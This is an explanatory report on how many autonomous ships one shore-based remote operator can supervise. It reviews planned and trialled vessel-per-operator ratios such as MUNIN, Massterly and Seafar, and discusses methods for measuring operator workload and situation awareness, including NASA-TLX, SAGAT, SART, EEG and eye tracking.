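# Workload and span of control when one operator supervises several autonomous ships

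## What does it mean to supervise several ships from shore?

On an autonomous ship, computers do some or all of the navigating and running of the machinery, under conditions that the ship's designers have specified and tested. People remain responsible for the ship, but they may work ashore in a remote operation centre (called a shore control centre in older texts), where remote operators monitor ships and control them when needed. The number of ships one operator is responsible for at a given time is the vessel-per-operator ratio, also called the operator's span of control. A ratio of one matches the arrangement at sea, where each ship has its own officer of the watch. Owners would like a higher ratio, but nobody has settled how high it can safely go.

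The field is young, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships only in May 2026. The code is voluntary, and IMO expects a binding version to enter into force in 2032. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that crewless or remotely operated ships are still limited in number, but that more are on trial. In Norway, a trial with three ships per operator began in February 2026, with crews still aboard, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes the same move from one vessel per operator to several among much smaller uncrewed craft that collect data at sea.

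### What the automation does and what it leaves to people

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* splits navigation into four jobs: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. An owner may automate any or all of them. On a ship that automates all four, the navigation system can draft the voyage plan but needs the master's approval to use or change one. Under way, it keeps the ship within set limits of the route and checks progress against the plan. It builds one picture of the traffic from radar, cameras and the position reports that other ships broadcast. When another ship comes too close, the system changes course or speed under the international collision regulations. If conditions require a departure from the plan, it alerts the master.

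Other systems monitor the engines and electrical supply for faults. This part of the job is fairly easy to move ashore, because a chief engineer already spends much of the day monitoring automated systems. Kongsberg Maritime, a Norwegian supplier of ship control systems, made that point in 2024 about a trial in which one engineer ashore would manage systems on three ships.

All of this works only inside what IMO calls the operational envelope, a description of the waters, traffic, weather and data links in which the ship can operate safely. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state, a preplanned condition that keeps it from doing harm. The right fallback depends on where the ship is. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* gives the example of a lost data link. In mid-ocean, with no other ship within 30 nautical miles, the ship might carry on for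 a while, but in the English Channel it should leave the traffic lane and stop. Some owners plan to limit autonomous operation to easy conditions. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a design for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be unmanned only in low-risk stretches such as open ocean.

The remote operator's remaining job is to understand what the automation is doing, check its decisions where appropriate, and step in. IMO asks that operators "always be able and prepared" to take over, and that they get "ample time" and enough information to form a picture of the situation first. The clause doesn't specify a number of minutes. These two demands are compatible enough when the operator supervises one ship, but they conflict when there are several, because an operator preparing to take over one ship is not preparing to take over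 the others.

### Four ways of working with a ship

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) lists the modes of work defined in ISO/TS 23860, an international vocabulary standard: monitoring, tactical control, strategic control and direct control. When considering how many ships one person can handle, it helps to divide the work a little differently, by how much of the operator's capacity each mode takes up.

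In monitoring, the operator watches the displays without changing anything, looking for problems such as a ship drifting towards the edge of its route or a bearing running warmer than it did an hour ago. Alarms draw attention to some of these problems.

Approving a proposed manoeuvre demands more of the operator. Porathe sketches a screen for this task, using the example of another ship that crosses from starboard and so has right of way. The automation proposes to turn to starboard and pass behind the other ship, and the screen shows this course as a solid green line with a certainty score of 98. Dashed green lines mark other lawful courses, and yellow and red lines mark courses that would break the rules. The operator can click on any of these lines. In an alarm, a timer counts down to the deadline for choosing. Porathe would give the operator only decisions with a time horizon of one to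 ten minutes and leave split-second decisions to the computer. The computer may already be carrying out its preferred plan while the operator thinks.

That last detail matters when ships share an operator. If the automation acts unless somebody objects, a ship whose operator is busy manoeuvres without a human check, whereas if it waits for approval, the ship does not manoeuvre. Porathe's screen comes from a desk study without user tests, so it is evidence only of what designers have in mind. Not every encounter ends with the automation carrying out its proposal. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, list four other outcomes: the operator rejects the proposal, the system detects the hazard but has no solution to offer, only the operator notices it, or nobody does. The first three end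 in manual work.

An operator can also give the automation an order, such as a lower speed or a new route, and let it work out the rudder and thrust. ISO calls this tactical control. Strategic control means giving such orders to a whole fleet, for example to save fuel under certain conditions.

Finally, in direct remote control, the operator overrides the automation and handles the ship's functions personally. Neurohr and colleagues expect this in locks and at difficult berths, where the automation reaches its limits. In their example, a ship enters an awkwardly shaped harbour. The operator first adjusts what the automation does and, if that is not enough, takes over individual functions.

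The first three modes can be shared among ships because the automation keeps steering between the operator's actions. An operator can check one ship, approve a turn on another and then set a new speed on a third. In direct control, nobody is steering if the operator looks away for a minute. A ship coming alongside moves with the wind, the current and its own momentum, and the operator has to see the effect of one thrust command before giving the next. An operator in direct control therefore has a span of control of one, however many ships are assigned to them.

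A colleague cannot help with part of the job either, because IMO rules out controlling a ship from more than one location at a time. In an emergency, it asks that dedicated operators be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. A hazard analysis that Zhang and colleagues review also suggests that direct control is more demanding than remote supervision, since it involved about 51% more control scenarios in the decision phase. However, the analysis only counted scenarios and did not measure operators' effort.

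### Workload, situation awareness and being out of the loop

Workload is the share of an operator's mental capacity that their current tasks take up. The number of ships alone is a poor guide to workload, which also depends on what the ships are doing. An operator docking one ship in a crosswind may be fully occupied, while the same operator may have almost nothing to do when supervising three ships in open ocean.

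Situation awareness has a standard definition from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which IMO's own definition follows closely. It has three levels: perception, understanding and prediction. For example, an operator sees a radar echo four miles off the starboard bow, understands that it is a vessel with nets out and that the operator's ship must keep clear, and predicts that the two will meet in about twelve minutes if neither turns. An operator with three ships needs this awareness for each one, without confusing them.

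The operator also has less information about each ship than someone on its bridge would. Zhang and colleagues point to the loss of "ship sense", the feel of the ship's motion and the view from the windows. In a simulator comparison they describe, an operator faced the same encounter twice, once with radar information alone and once with a narrow camera view added. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, and said afterwards that a full view would have allowed an earlier judgement. One operator's account proves little about operators in general, but it shows how the same traffic can lead to different decisions when the display changes.

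An operator is out of the loop when he or she has followed the automation so loosely that he or she is slow to notice a problem and to take over. Porathe describes an operator who has been busy with other ships when an unexpected alarm comes from one that he or she has not looked at for some time. The operator must then find out where the ship is, what is near it and what the automation has been doing before he or she can do anything useful. Porathe compares this with the Air France accident of 2009, when ice blocked an airliner's speed sensors and the automation handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their displays. Unlike the shore operator, those pilots were on board and had only one craft to manage.

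An operator supervising a single ship falls out of the loop mostly through boredom. With several ships, this can also happen because the operator has to neglect the others while attending to one. Adding ships to relieve boredom may therefore not keep the operator in the loop.

### Why owners want a ratio above one

*Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, July 2026) reports three reasons that researchers and suppliers in Norway give for autonomous ships: lower crew costs, relief from a shortage of officers, and smaller ships that use less energy. These researchers and suppliers develop the technology themselves. The three reasons depend to different degrees on how many ships each operator supervises.

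The number of ships per operator affects crew cost most directly. If each operator supervises one ship, a hypothetical fleet of twelve ships that need watching day and night requires twelve operators on duty at all times. Filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes nearly five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for leave and sickness.

| Ships per operator | Operators on duty for twelve ships | Posts saved compared with a ratio of one |
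|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 |

Going from one ship per operator to two saves six posts, and going from two to six saves another four. The saving shrinks as the ratio rises, and any operators the centre keeps in reserve for difficult moments reduce it further. An owner therefore has a strong reason to go from one ship per operator to two or three, but a much weaker reason to go to six.

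A similar argument applies to the officer shortage. Krogness cites a 2021 forecast by two shipping associations, BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping, that the industry would be short of around 89,000 officers by 2026. Shore work may widen the pool of applicants, since it suits family life better and is open to wheelchair users who could not work on board. But the IMO wants remote operators to be at least as qualified as seafarers, so a centre with one operator per ship draws on the same scarce people. Each ship needs fewer watchkeepers only if each operator supervises more ships.

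A ship without a crew can be smaller because it needs no living quarters, and this saving does not depend on how many ships each operator supervises. Krogness gives the example of Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel for mapping and inspecting the seabed, which cuts emissions by 90% and crew requirements by 75%. Cargo ships cannot shrink nearly as far because they still need room for cargo. Håvard Nordahl of the research institute SINTEF Ocean concludes that they must become independent enough for one crew to oversee several. Small cargo ships have a further reason to share a crew, because each spreads its operator's wages over less cargo.

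### An illustration: one hour and ten minutes at the desk

In the following invented watch, one operator supervises three ships: a small container ship on a coastal route, an electric barge crossing a fjord, and a bulk carrier in open water.

Between two and three in the morning, the operator checks each of the three ships once, for ten minutes. That figure comes from an earlier design, described by Zhang and colleagues, in which the operator spends about that long on each ship every hour. She compares the ship's position with its plan, looks at the traffic and reads the engine values. At 02:25 the container ship's automation proposes a small turn to clear a yacht, and she approves it within a minute. This adds up to 31 minutes of work, and for the other 29 she has nothing to do but cannot leave. The screens hardly change, her mind wanders, and by the end of the hour her idea of where the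 container ship is heading is somewhat out of date.

At 03:00 the barge, ten minutes from its quay, loses one of its two thrusters. Its automation cannot berth with only one, so it sends an intervention request, a call for a human decision or manual control. The operator takes direct control, which will occupy her for the full ten minutes. At 03:02 the container ship meets a group of fishing boats. Its automation proposes a turn to seaward and starts a four-minute countdown. Checking the proposal properly would take her three minutes. At 03:04 the bulk carrier raises an alarm for high cooling-water temperature, which would take her another four minutes to deal with.

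She orders the barge to hold its position off the quay and turns to the container ship. It has altered course twice since her last check, so she spends the first minute working out why its heading has changed. The countdown runs out at 03:06 and the automation makes its turn. The turn was probably right, but nobody has checked it. Meanwhile the barge, on one thruster, is drifting towards some moored yachts, and she has to go back to it. Nobody answers the bulk carrier's alarm until a colleague takes over that ship at 03:08.

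There has been no collision, but the three ships required 17 minutes of the operator's work in ten minutes, after requiring 31 minutes in the previous hour. Her tasks fill less than 70% of the whole seventy minutes, which would look quite comfortable on a staffing plan.

Designers have planned for such moments. In the arrangement Krogness describes, the screens show only the most critical information while all is well and switch to a full view of a ship that runs into difficulty. If several ships do so at once, another crew takes responsibility. IMO also asks that a desk with alerts from several ships be able to transfer a chosen ship's alerts to another desk. However, the colleague who took over the bulk carrier at 03:08 had not been watching it and first had to find out what was going on.

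## How many ships per operator have been planned, and how many are supervised today?

The operator in that invented watch had three ships. MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015, planned to give each operator six. Massterly, which runs a remote operation centre in Norway, has reached three, but its operator looks after machinery while other people navigate from the ships' bridges. The number of ships per operator is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which job the operator does and who is still aboard.

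### MUNIN's plan for a hundred ships

MUNIN designed its centre around a 200-metre dry bulk carrier on long ocean voyages. A crew would take the ship out of port and leave it at about the point where the pilot gets off, and another team would board before arrival. The ship would be unmanned only between those points, with the automation in charge and people ashore monitoring it.

In *Control centre for unmanned ships*, Rødseth (2014) described a centre that would serve 100 ships, with one operator for every six ships. Each group of five operators and 30 ships would share a supervisor, an engineer, a captain, a situation room, and a relief operator with a separate six-ship desk.

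*Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes what these people would do. The operator checks six dashboards, one per ship, whose flags turn yellow or red when a value leaves its normal range. If the operator can't handle a problem alone, the supervisor reallocates work and calls in the engineer or the captain, who is legally responsible for the ships. When a ship needs precise handling, the captain and the operator steer it from the situation room.

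So the ratio of six leaves out a good many people. Thirty ships need five operators and four others, which makes nine people, or just over three ships per person. An owner who budgeted for the operators alone would be short of nearly half the staff. (The captain and the engineer might be on call at night, which would improve the figure somewhat.)

The plan can handle only one ship that needs close attention at a time, which the ratio doesn't show. When an operator takes one ship to the situation room, the relief operator can take over the other five. But if a second ship among the 30 needs close handling at the same time, the room is occupied and the relief operator is busy. Rødseth doesn't say whether the relief operator is there to cover these situations or meal breaks. If the role is to cover breaks, the relief operator may be unavailable even when only one ship needs close handling.

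### Where the six came from

MUNIN's researchers seem to have assumed the number of ships per operator. In March 2014, Rødseth presented the staffing list under the heading "Assumptions". A month later, Porathe presented nearly the same list under the same heading in *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels* (2014), adding that it applied to "mature technology". Neither gave a calculation. In May, Porathe still called the number "one of the points to be determined" in *Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels* (2014), and expected it to depend heavily on the displays.

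By the end of the project, MacKinnon and colleagues were testing the hypothesis that one operator could supervise six ships. Their simulator trials did not settle whether one operator can cope with two events at once.

MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator may come from its assumed monitoring routine. *CMOROC Appendix B* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), a review for the European Maritime Safety Agency, reports that MUNIN assumed the same routine as in the invented watch, ten minutes with each ship once an hour, which allows for six ships. But the review doesn't present this as the origin of the figure, and the designers could just as well have started from six ships and divided up the hour.

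If the figure of six ships per operator comes from giving each ship a ten-minute check every hour, its basis is weak, because routine checks fill the whole hour. A ten-minute problem on one ship would either delay the whole round by ten minutes or leave another ship two hours between checks. An operator might shorten the checks on ships whose flags are all green, and the designers may have intended this, but then the ten-minute check would no longer explain why the figure is six.

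The figure of six ships per operator was also meant for the open ocean, where hours can pass without an encounter, and not for coastal traffic. MUNIN did not plan for autonomous control in congested or restricted waters, and Porathe's slides rule out unmanned ships in the Singapore Strait "for a long time".

### Massterly moved the engineering watch ashore

Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, serves three battery-powered ships from its centre in Horten: the container ship Yara Birkeland, and Marit and Therese, which carry goods across the Oslofjord for the grocery company ASKO. In the Chief-to-Shore project, the chief engineer would work from shore. Kongsberg Maritime lists power management, ballast water and deck machinery among the systems the engineer would monitor and control, but not steering or collision avoidance. During the tests, the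 master and the navigator were to stay aboard, in contact with the centre by radio and camera.

The plan included all three ships from the start. DNV, a classification society that checks ships against technical standards, approved the concept in principle in 2024. Kongsberg Maritime hoped for full approval by the end of that year, but it took longer. According to WorkBoat365, Massterly got approval to run one ship from shore in July 2025 and two ships per operator in October. The three-ship trial followed in February 2026, after internal testing.

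On the first three-ship shift, technician Kenneth Vestly worked from Horten with bridge teams on all three vessels. He credited the good tools but said that talking with the crews made the arrangement work. The crews' help is a reason for caution about the ratio. A technician who can ask someone aboard what a pump sounds like has an easier job than one who has only the screens, so supervising three crewed ships may well be less work than supervising two uncrewed ones.

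Crews have shrunk, but the ships still carry people. Kongsberg reports that Yara Birkeland's crew fell from five to three, with a cut to two planned once the technician moved ashore. In July 2026, Krogness found Marit awaiting final approval, with two people aboard who could take control if necessary. If the other two ships also sail with two each, the fleet needs six people afloat and one ashore. That is two fewer people per watch than with an engineer on every ship. A larger reduction will be possible only when nobody is needed on the bridges.

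Kongsberg's account also shows that people use "oversee" loosely. It describes Roger Holm, in Horten, as having all three ships to oversee while Yara Birkeland still had its technician aboard. By that count, one person was already supervising three ships before the trial began. The approvals of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence because they concern a shore post that takes over work from someone on the ship.

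Massterly's experience therefore supports only the claim that one technician can supervise the machinery of three small electric ships on short routes, with people on their bridges. The trial was not designed to test whether one navigator could supervise the same three ships.

### A Nordic plan for four to six ferries

In one plan that does cover navigation, a team of two navigators and one engineer would supervise four to six ships. At least one of the 44 professionals observed and interviewed for *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) envisioned this arrangement. Of the 44, 27 had a background in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical work. The two researchers, who work for the equipment supplier ABB, visited electric and hybrid ferries, remote operation centres, a pilotage service and a training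 academy, mostly in the Nordic countries. Ro-ro ferries are ships that vehicles drive on and off.

If the navigators divide the ships equally, each is responsible for two or three, while the engineer is responsible for all four to six. The team handles 1.3 to 2 ships per person on duty, well below MUNIN's figure of just over three, although both arrangements could be described as "six ships".

Ferries are also busier than bulk carriers. The crossings in the study often take 10 to 30 minutes. If a crossing takes 20 minutes and each stop lasts ten (the stop length is a guess), every ferry docks twice an hour, and a navigator with three ferries has a docking and a departure every ten minutes on average. This may be manageable if the automation docks reliably and the navigator only has to watch, but even three ferries are too many if it often needs help.

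The engineer's workload may limit the number of ships more than the navigators' workload does. On the ferries that Man and Persson visited, the automatic charging equipment failed repeatedly, with misaligned sensors and trouble connecting and disconnecting. Six ferries on the timetable above make twelve stops an hour. If they charge at most of those stops, a single engineer could face a new connection every few minutes. Yet the plan gives the engineer twice as many ships as each navigator. Massterly's three-ship trial doesn't show whether the engineer's workload is the tighter limit, since the ships' crews could help.

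At another centre in the study, a backup operator temporarily takes over monitoring of the whole fleet when a critical event on one ship occupies the operator. Participants thought this arrangement could be fragile at a larger scale. If two operators were busy at once, a single backup would have to take over both sets of ships without having watched either. A large centre would need several backups, or some way to hand ships to operators who are already following part of the fleet.

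The study also found disagreement about who would be in charge. One organisation planned to let captains keep authority at first and expand the centre's responsibilities in phases, but it had mostly not worked out how control would pass between captains and the centre. Some navigators wanted people aboard to keep control of manoeuvring for the near future, while a fleet engineer at one centre wanted the centre to have control from the start. Who has authority affects the ratio of ships to operators, because a shore operator who only advises a captain can follow more ships than one who has to act.

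The second arrangement is financially attractive. One centre told Man and Persson that its business model depended largely on cutting crew costs, which it put at 50 to 60 percent of operating costs on short routes, and that the requirement to keep crews aboard undermined this. None of these staffing ideas is a tested ratio of ships to operators. The study is exploratory, and its participants were often describing how they expected to work.

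### Survey craft, barges and a Japanese container ship

Companies that run fleets of small uncrewed craft say little about how many each operator supervises, though these fleets seem a natural place to look for higher ratios because nobody is aboard. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, writes that his company, Ocean Infinity, can have several vessels out at once on coastal surveillance in the Middle East under a single shore centre, but he doesn't say how many operators the centre has. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) describes a centre for long-range survey craft where qualified master mariners serve as pilots and keep a continuous watch, but it gives no ratio either. Survey specialists work in the same room, so even a published number of craft per pilot would understate the staff each craft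 needs. The lack of published ratios is consistent with Gilissen's view that the industry is only beginning to move beyond one vessel per operator.

There are also figures for inland shipping, but they are easy to misread. Seafar, a company in Antwerp, steers barges from shore. *Scaling Remote Operations in Inland Shipping* (Kia, 2026) reports more than 55 vessels equipped and over 25,000 hours of operation. According to Business in Antwerp's *Semi-autonomous inland shipping*, the Antwerp centre had six control stations in 2022, was operating 12 vessels and could operate 20. At capacity, that is a little over three vessels per station, which looks like Massterly's ratio.

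But the vessels don't all need a shore operator at the same time. Workboat365's *HGK Shipping's First Remote Operation of a Hazardous Goods Vessel* reports that the tanker Walcheren sails up to 18 hours a day, and that an operator ashore steers it for four of those hours. This lets the owner replace one of the two skippers aboard with a sailor. According to Transport Journal, the permit for this was at first valid for one year. Six control stations staffed around the clock provide 144 hours a day, enough for 36 vessels at four hours each. A capacity of 20 therefore doesn't require any operator to steer more than one vessel at a time. The owner still saves labour, because operators serve different ships one after another.

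Seafar's own descriptions fit this reading. Jung and colleagues list a two-captain rule among Seafar's working methods, so that a second person checks the first. Seafar's *Driving innovation* describes making one shore captain responsible for several vessels as a future step, and Kia lists the move from one vessel to several among the changes captains face.

Container News' *SEAFAR to launch Germany’s first Remote Operations Centre* describes three stations for skippers at Seafar's centre in Duisburg and one for a traffic controller, who follows all the vessels in the background. Jung and colleagues describe a similar division in a 2021 Kongsberg Maritime concept, with fleet monitoring on one floor and remote steering on another. Such a centre has no single ratio of ships to operators, because the person who monitors may have the whole fleet while the person who steers has one ship.

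Seafar has gone further than Massterly by removing the crew from a barge, whereas Massterly kept people aboard as it added ships. Jung and colleagues describe tests with a small barge in Flanders that had a crew aboard in 2019, only a technical superintendent in 2020 and nobody in 2021. A skipper ashore was responsible for the barge. Progress on the Rhine has been slower. The CCNR, the commission that regulates navigation on the river, recommended three pilot projects in late 2023 in which the boatmaster aboard keeps ultimate responsibility and can step in at any time. Having one operator supervise several uncrewed cargo ships would require both removing the crews and adding ships.

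Japan's MEGURI2040 programme gives no ratio above one ship per operator either. Its DFFAS project built what it called a fleet operation centre, but Jung and colleagues describe its use with a single container ship, the Suzaku, on a 424-mile round trip between Tsu-Matsusaka and Tokyo. The project defined four states for a ship: running without the operator, under active monitoring, under remote control as a fallback, or under its own emergency fallback. A centre with several ships could use such states to count how many need a person at a given moment, which would be more informative than the total number of ships.

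### The ratios side by side

| Who | Ships per operator | Function supervised | People aboard | Plan or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIN (Rødseth) | 6 | Navigation and machinery, with a shared captain and engineer | None in open ocean; crew near port | Plan, 2014 |
| Massterly (WorkBoat365) | 2 | Machinery | Bridge crews | Approved October 2025 |
| Massterly (WorkBoat365) | 3 | Machinery | Bridge crews; two people on Marit in July 2026 | Trial from February 2026 |
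| Nordic ferries (Man and Persson) | 2–3 per navigator if shared equally; 4–6 per engineer | Navigation and machinery | Not specified | Plan, reported 2026 |
| Tanker Walcheren (Workboat365) | 1 | Steering, four hours a day | One skipper and one sailor | Practice |
| Suzaku, Japan (Jung and colleagues) | One ship for the whole centre | Monitoring and remote fallback | Crew aboard | Demonstration, 2020–2022 project |
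| Ocean Infinity (Haagensen) | Several per centre; number per operator not given | Monitoring and intervention | None | Practice, 2026 |

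## How are a remote operator's workload and situation awareness measured?

Researchers measure workload and situation awareness indirectly, by asking operators questions, recording signals from their bodies and timing what they do. The number of ships is a poor guide to workload, and an observer can't tell whether operators are coping just by watching them look at screens. The best-known methods come from aviation, where the person under study usually managed only one aircraft.

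### Asking operators about their workload

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland developed it from ratings of ten workload factors in 16 experiments. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and their own performance. Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100, and a higher number means a heavier load. The performance scale runs from good to poor, and NASA admits in its manual that this order has confused some people.

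The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a scale, from zero to five, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15. The operator in the invented watch might fill in the form like this after her ten busy minutes:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
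|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal demand | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 65 | 1 | 65 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,165 |

Her score is 1,165 divided by 15, or about 78.

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, called the raw TLX. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) explains that they do this because it saves time and because the raw and weighted scores correlate closely in some studies. In this example, though, the raw score is only 62.5, mainly because physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, now counts as much as time pressure. Comparing a weighted score from one experiment with a raw score from another can therefore mislead.

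The NASA-TLX weights can also distort the workload score. *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) points out that an operator who chooses consistently between pairs of scales always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale then gets a third of the total weight and the bottom one gets none, even if the operator thinks all six matter almost equally.

A score of 78 is also hard to interpret because NASA's manual sets no level at which workload becomes too high. Comparing scores can suggest that the same operators found four ships harder than two, but it can't establish that four is too many. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) tested NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire on a typical computer task. They found little evidence that the two agreed or that either was sensitive enough to be useful. Supervising ships is a different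 task, but it is also done at a screen, so their findings probably apply to some extent.

### Measuring workload without asking

A secondary task is a small extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If the operator presses it more slowly with three ships than with one, the extra ships are probably taking up capacity that was free before. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, describe a version for air traffic controllers in which the experimenter telephones and asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to pick up the phone indicates workload, and the time to a correct answer indicates situation awareness. This would suit a remote operation centre, where answering calls is part of the job. But the calls add to the workload that the experimenter wants to measure, and a sensible operator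 ignores the phone in an emergency, which leaves the experimenter without a measure of how busy she is.

Heart rate tends to rise under mental strain, and the intervals between beats tend to become more even. A wristband can record both without interrupting the operator, but coffee, movement and the time of day also affect them. Different heartbeat measures can also give conflicting results. Li, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue*, recorded six navigation students who each controlled one simulated container ship for four hours by day and four hours by night. Their heart rates averaged 77 beats per minute by day and 81 by night. The overall spread of the intervals between beats was significantly smaller at night, but the differences between successive intervals did not change significantly.

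Pupils widen within a second or so of mental effort, so pupil size is useful for detecting short peaks in workload. But pupils respond much more strongly to light. When an operator turns from a dark camera picture to a bright chart, her pupils will shrink however hard she is thinking, so the experimenter has to control the brightness of every display.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands, from slow theta waves through alpha and beta to fast gamma waves, and researchers look for bands that strengthen or weaken as the work gets harder. EEG can follow changes from second to second. But it picks up muscle activity too, so a clenched jaw can be mistaken for a change in beta or gamma brain activity.

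### An EEG study with three and five ships

In *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, Kari, Gausdal and Steinert tried EEG in 2022 on three people who worked in the maritime sector but had no experience as remote operators. Each participant wore a cap with 32 electrodes, first while reading a book or newspaper to provide a baseline, then while supervising ships in an easy scenario and a hard one. Each recording lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

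In the easy scenario, the participant watched three container ships between Kristiansund and Trondheim in daylight, with a moderate wind and at least five other vessels around. The hard scenario had five ships at night in a more difficult channel, with poor visibility, strong wind, at least 15 other vessels, radio calls and two accident risks.

All three participants gave the hard scenario a higher NASA-TLX score, with increases from 3.2 to 18.5, from 7.5 to 11.9 and from 5.2 to 16.6. The direction is believable, but the size of the change is hard to interpret because Kari and colleagues describe a rating scale of 1 to 7, and a weighted average of such ratings can't exceed 7.

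The participants also reported an average of four points more stress from the number of ships (p = 0.02) and more stress from the weather, and their beta and gamma activity rose. The researchers conclude that supervising more ships raises stress. That may well be true, but the experiment can't separate the effect of ship number from everything else that changed. Five ships always came with strong wind and darkness, so the rise in brain activity could be partly or wholly due to those conditions.

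The finding that radio calls made no significant difference is weaker than it looks. The paper prints a p-value of 0.94, but the test statistic beside it gives 0.094. With three participants, a result like that leaves plenty of room for a real effect. (The p-value for overall workload has a similar slip: the paper prints 0.15, but the statistic gives 0.015, which supports the researchers' conclusion.)

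The EEG results varied widely between people. The first participant reported by far the largest rise in workload, yet his electrodes showed at most a low correlation with the number of ships or the weather. The strongest correlations in the other two participants came from different electrodes. It is also unclear from earlier work whether EEG activity should rise or fall with workload. Kari and colleagues review a flight-simulator experiment in which Dussault and colleagues found more beta and gamma activity in some brain regions when pilots were resting than when they were flying. EEG is therefore a long way from working as a warning to supervisors that an operator has too many ships.

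### Testing situation awareness by freezing the simulation

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the situation. For a remote operator, the questions might test perception ("How far is the nearest vessel from the barge?"), understanding ("Which of the two has to give way?") and prediction ("Which of your ships will need you next?"). The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's data, and the score is usually the share of correct answers.

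SAGAT has better support than other measures of situation awareness. Salmon and colleagues compared it with a self-rating and an interview technique in a military planning exercise, and only SAGAT scores correlated significantly with task performance. The three methods did not correlate significantly with one another, which suggests that they measured different things. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, also finds SAGAT the most thoroughly validated method, but cautions that the favourable evidence comes from a few reviews that may not be independent.

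This method only works in a simulator, because researchers can't freeze a real ship to ask questions. Even in a simulator, the stops interrupt the work, and an operator who expects questions about all of the ships may check them more evenly than she normally would.

### Asking operators to rate their own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids the interruption. Once the task is over, the operator gives ten ratings, often on a scale of 1 to 7. Three concern the demand on attention: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four concern the supply of attention: alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. The other three concern understanding: the quantity and quality of the information, and familiarity with the situation. The score is understanding minus the excess of demand over supply:

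SART = U − (D − S)

After her ten busy minutes, the operator might rate the three demand items at 6 each, for a total of 18. Her supply ratings of 6, 5, 4 and 1 add up to 16, and her understanding ratings of 4, 3 and 3 add up to 10. Demand exceeds supply by 2, so her score is 10 − 2 = 8.

She would probably have scored much higher after the quiet hour before, when demand was low and she felt she understood everything. Yet by the end of that hour, her idea of where the container ship was heading was out of date. Operators can't report what they don't know they have missed, which is a serious weakness when the aim is to find out whether someone has lost track of a ship.

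SART also overlaps with workload. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people watch for hazards around one simulated car or drone at a time. The demand part of SART correlated with NASA-TLX in all six test conditions (coefficients from 0.55 to 0.90). A drop in the SART score may therefore mean only that the work got harder. Reporting the three parts separately, as Wang and colleagues do, at least shows when a drop comes from the demand part.

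### Eye tracking and a Japanese simulator study

An eye tracker continuously records which screen the operator is looking at and for how long, and the operator doesn't have to answer any questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* cites evidence that eye fixations predict SAGAT scores. However, an operator can look at a radar echo while thinking about another ship.

In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues combined eye tracking with a modified form of SAGAT. Three people from Japan's National Maritime Research Institute each supervised a simulated 16.5-metre ship following a route of 11 waypoints. Between the second and third waypoints, the remote system broke down and the screen showing the view ahead failed. The experimenters paused the simulation and interviewed the operator, who then steered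 manually until the view came back and the ship had rejoined its route. A second breakdown between the eighth and ninth waypoints ended the run, and the experimenters interviewed the operator again.

At each planned stop, the interviewers asked the operators what information they had used and what they intended to do. The operators wanted to know their own ship's position, speed and rudder angle, the positions and headings of other ships, and where there was clear water to steer for. Nobody marked the answers right or wrong, so the study shows what operators look for but not how good their awareness was.

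Their eyes moved in very different ways:

| Operator | View ahead, first part → second part | Chart, first part → second part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% → 26% | 34% → 52% |
| 2 | 92% → 79% | 3% → 12% |
| 3 | 72% → 73% | 15% → 22% |

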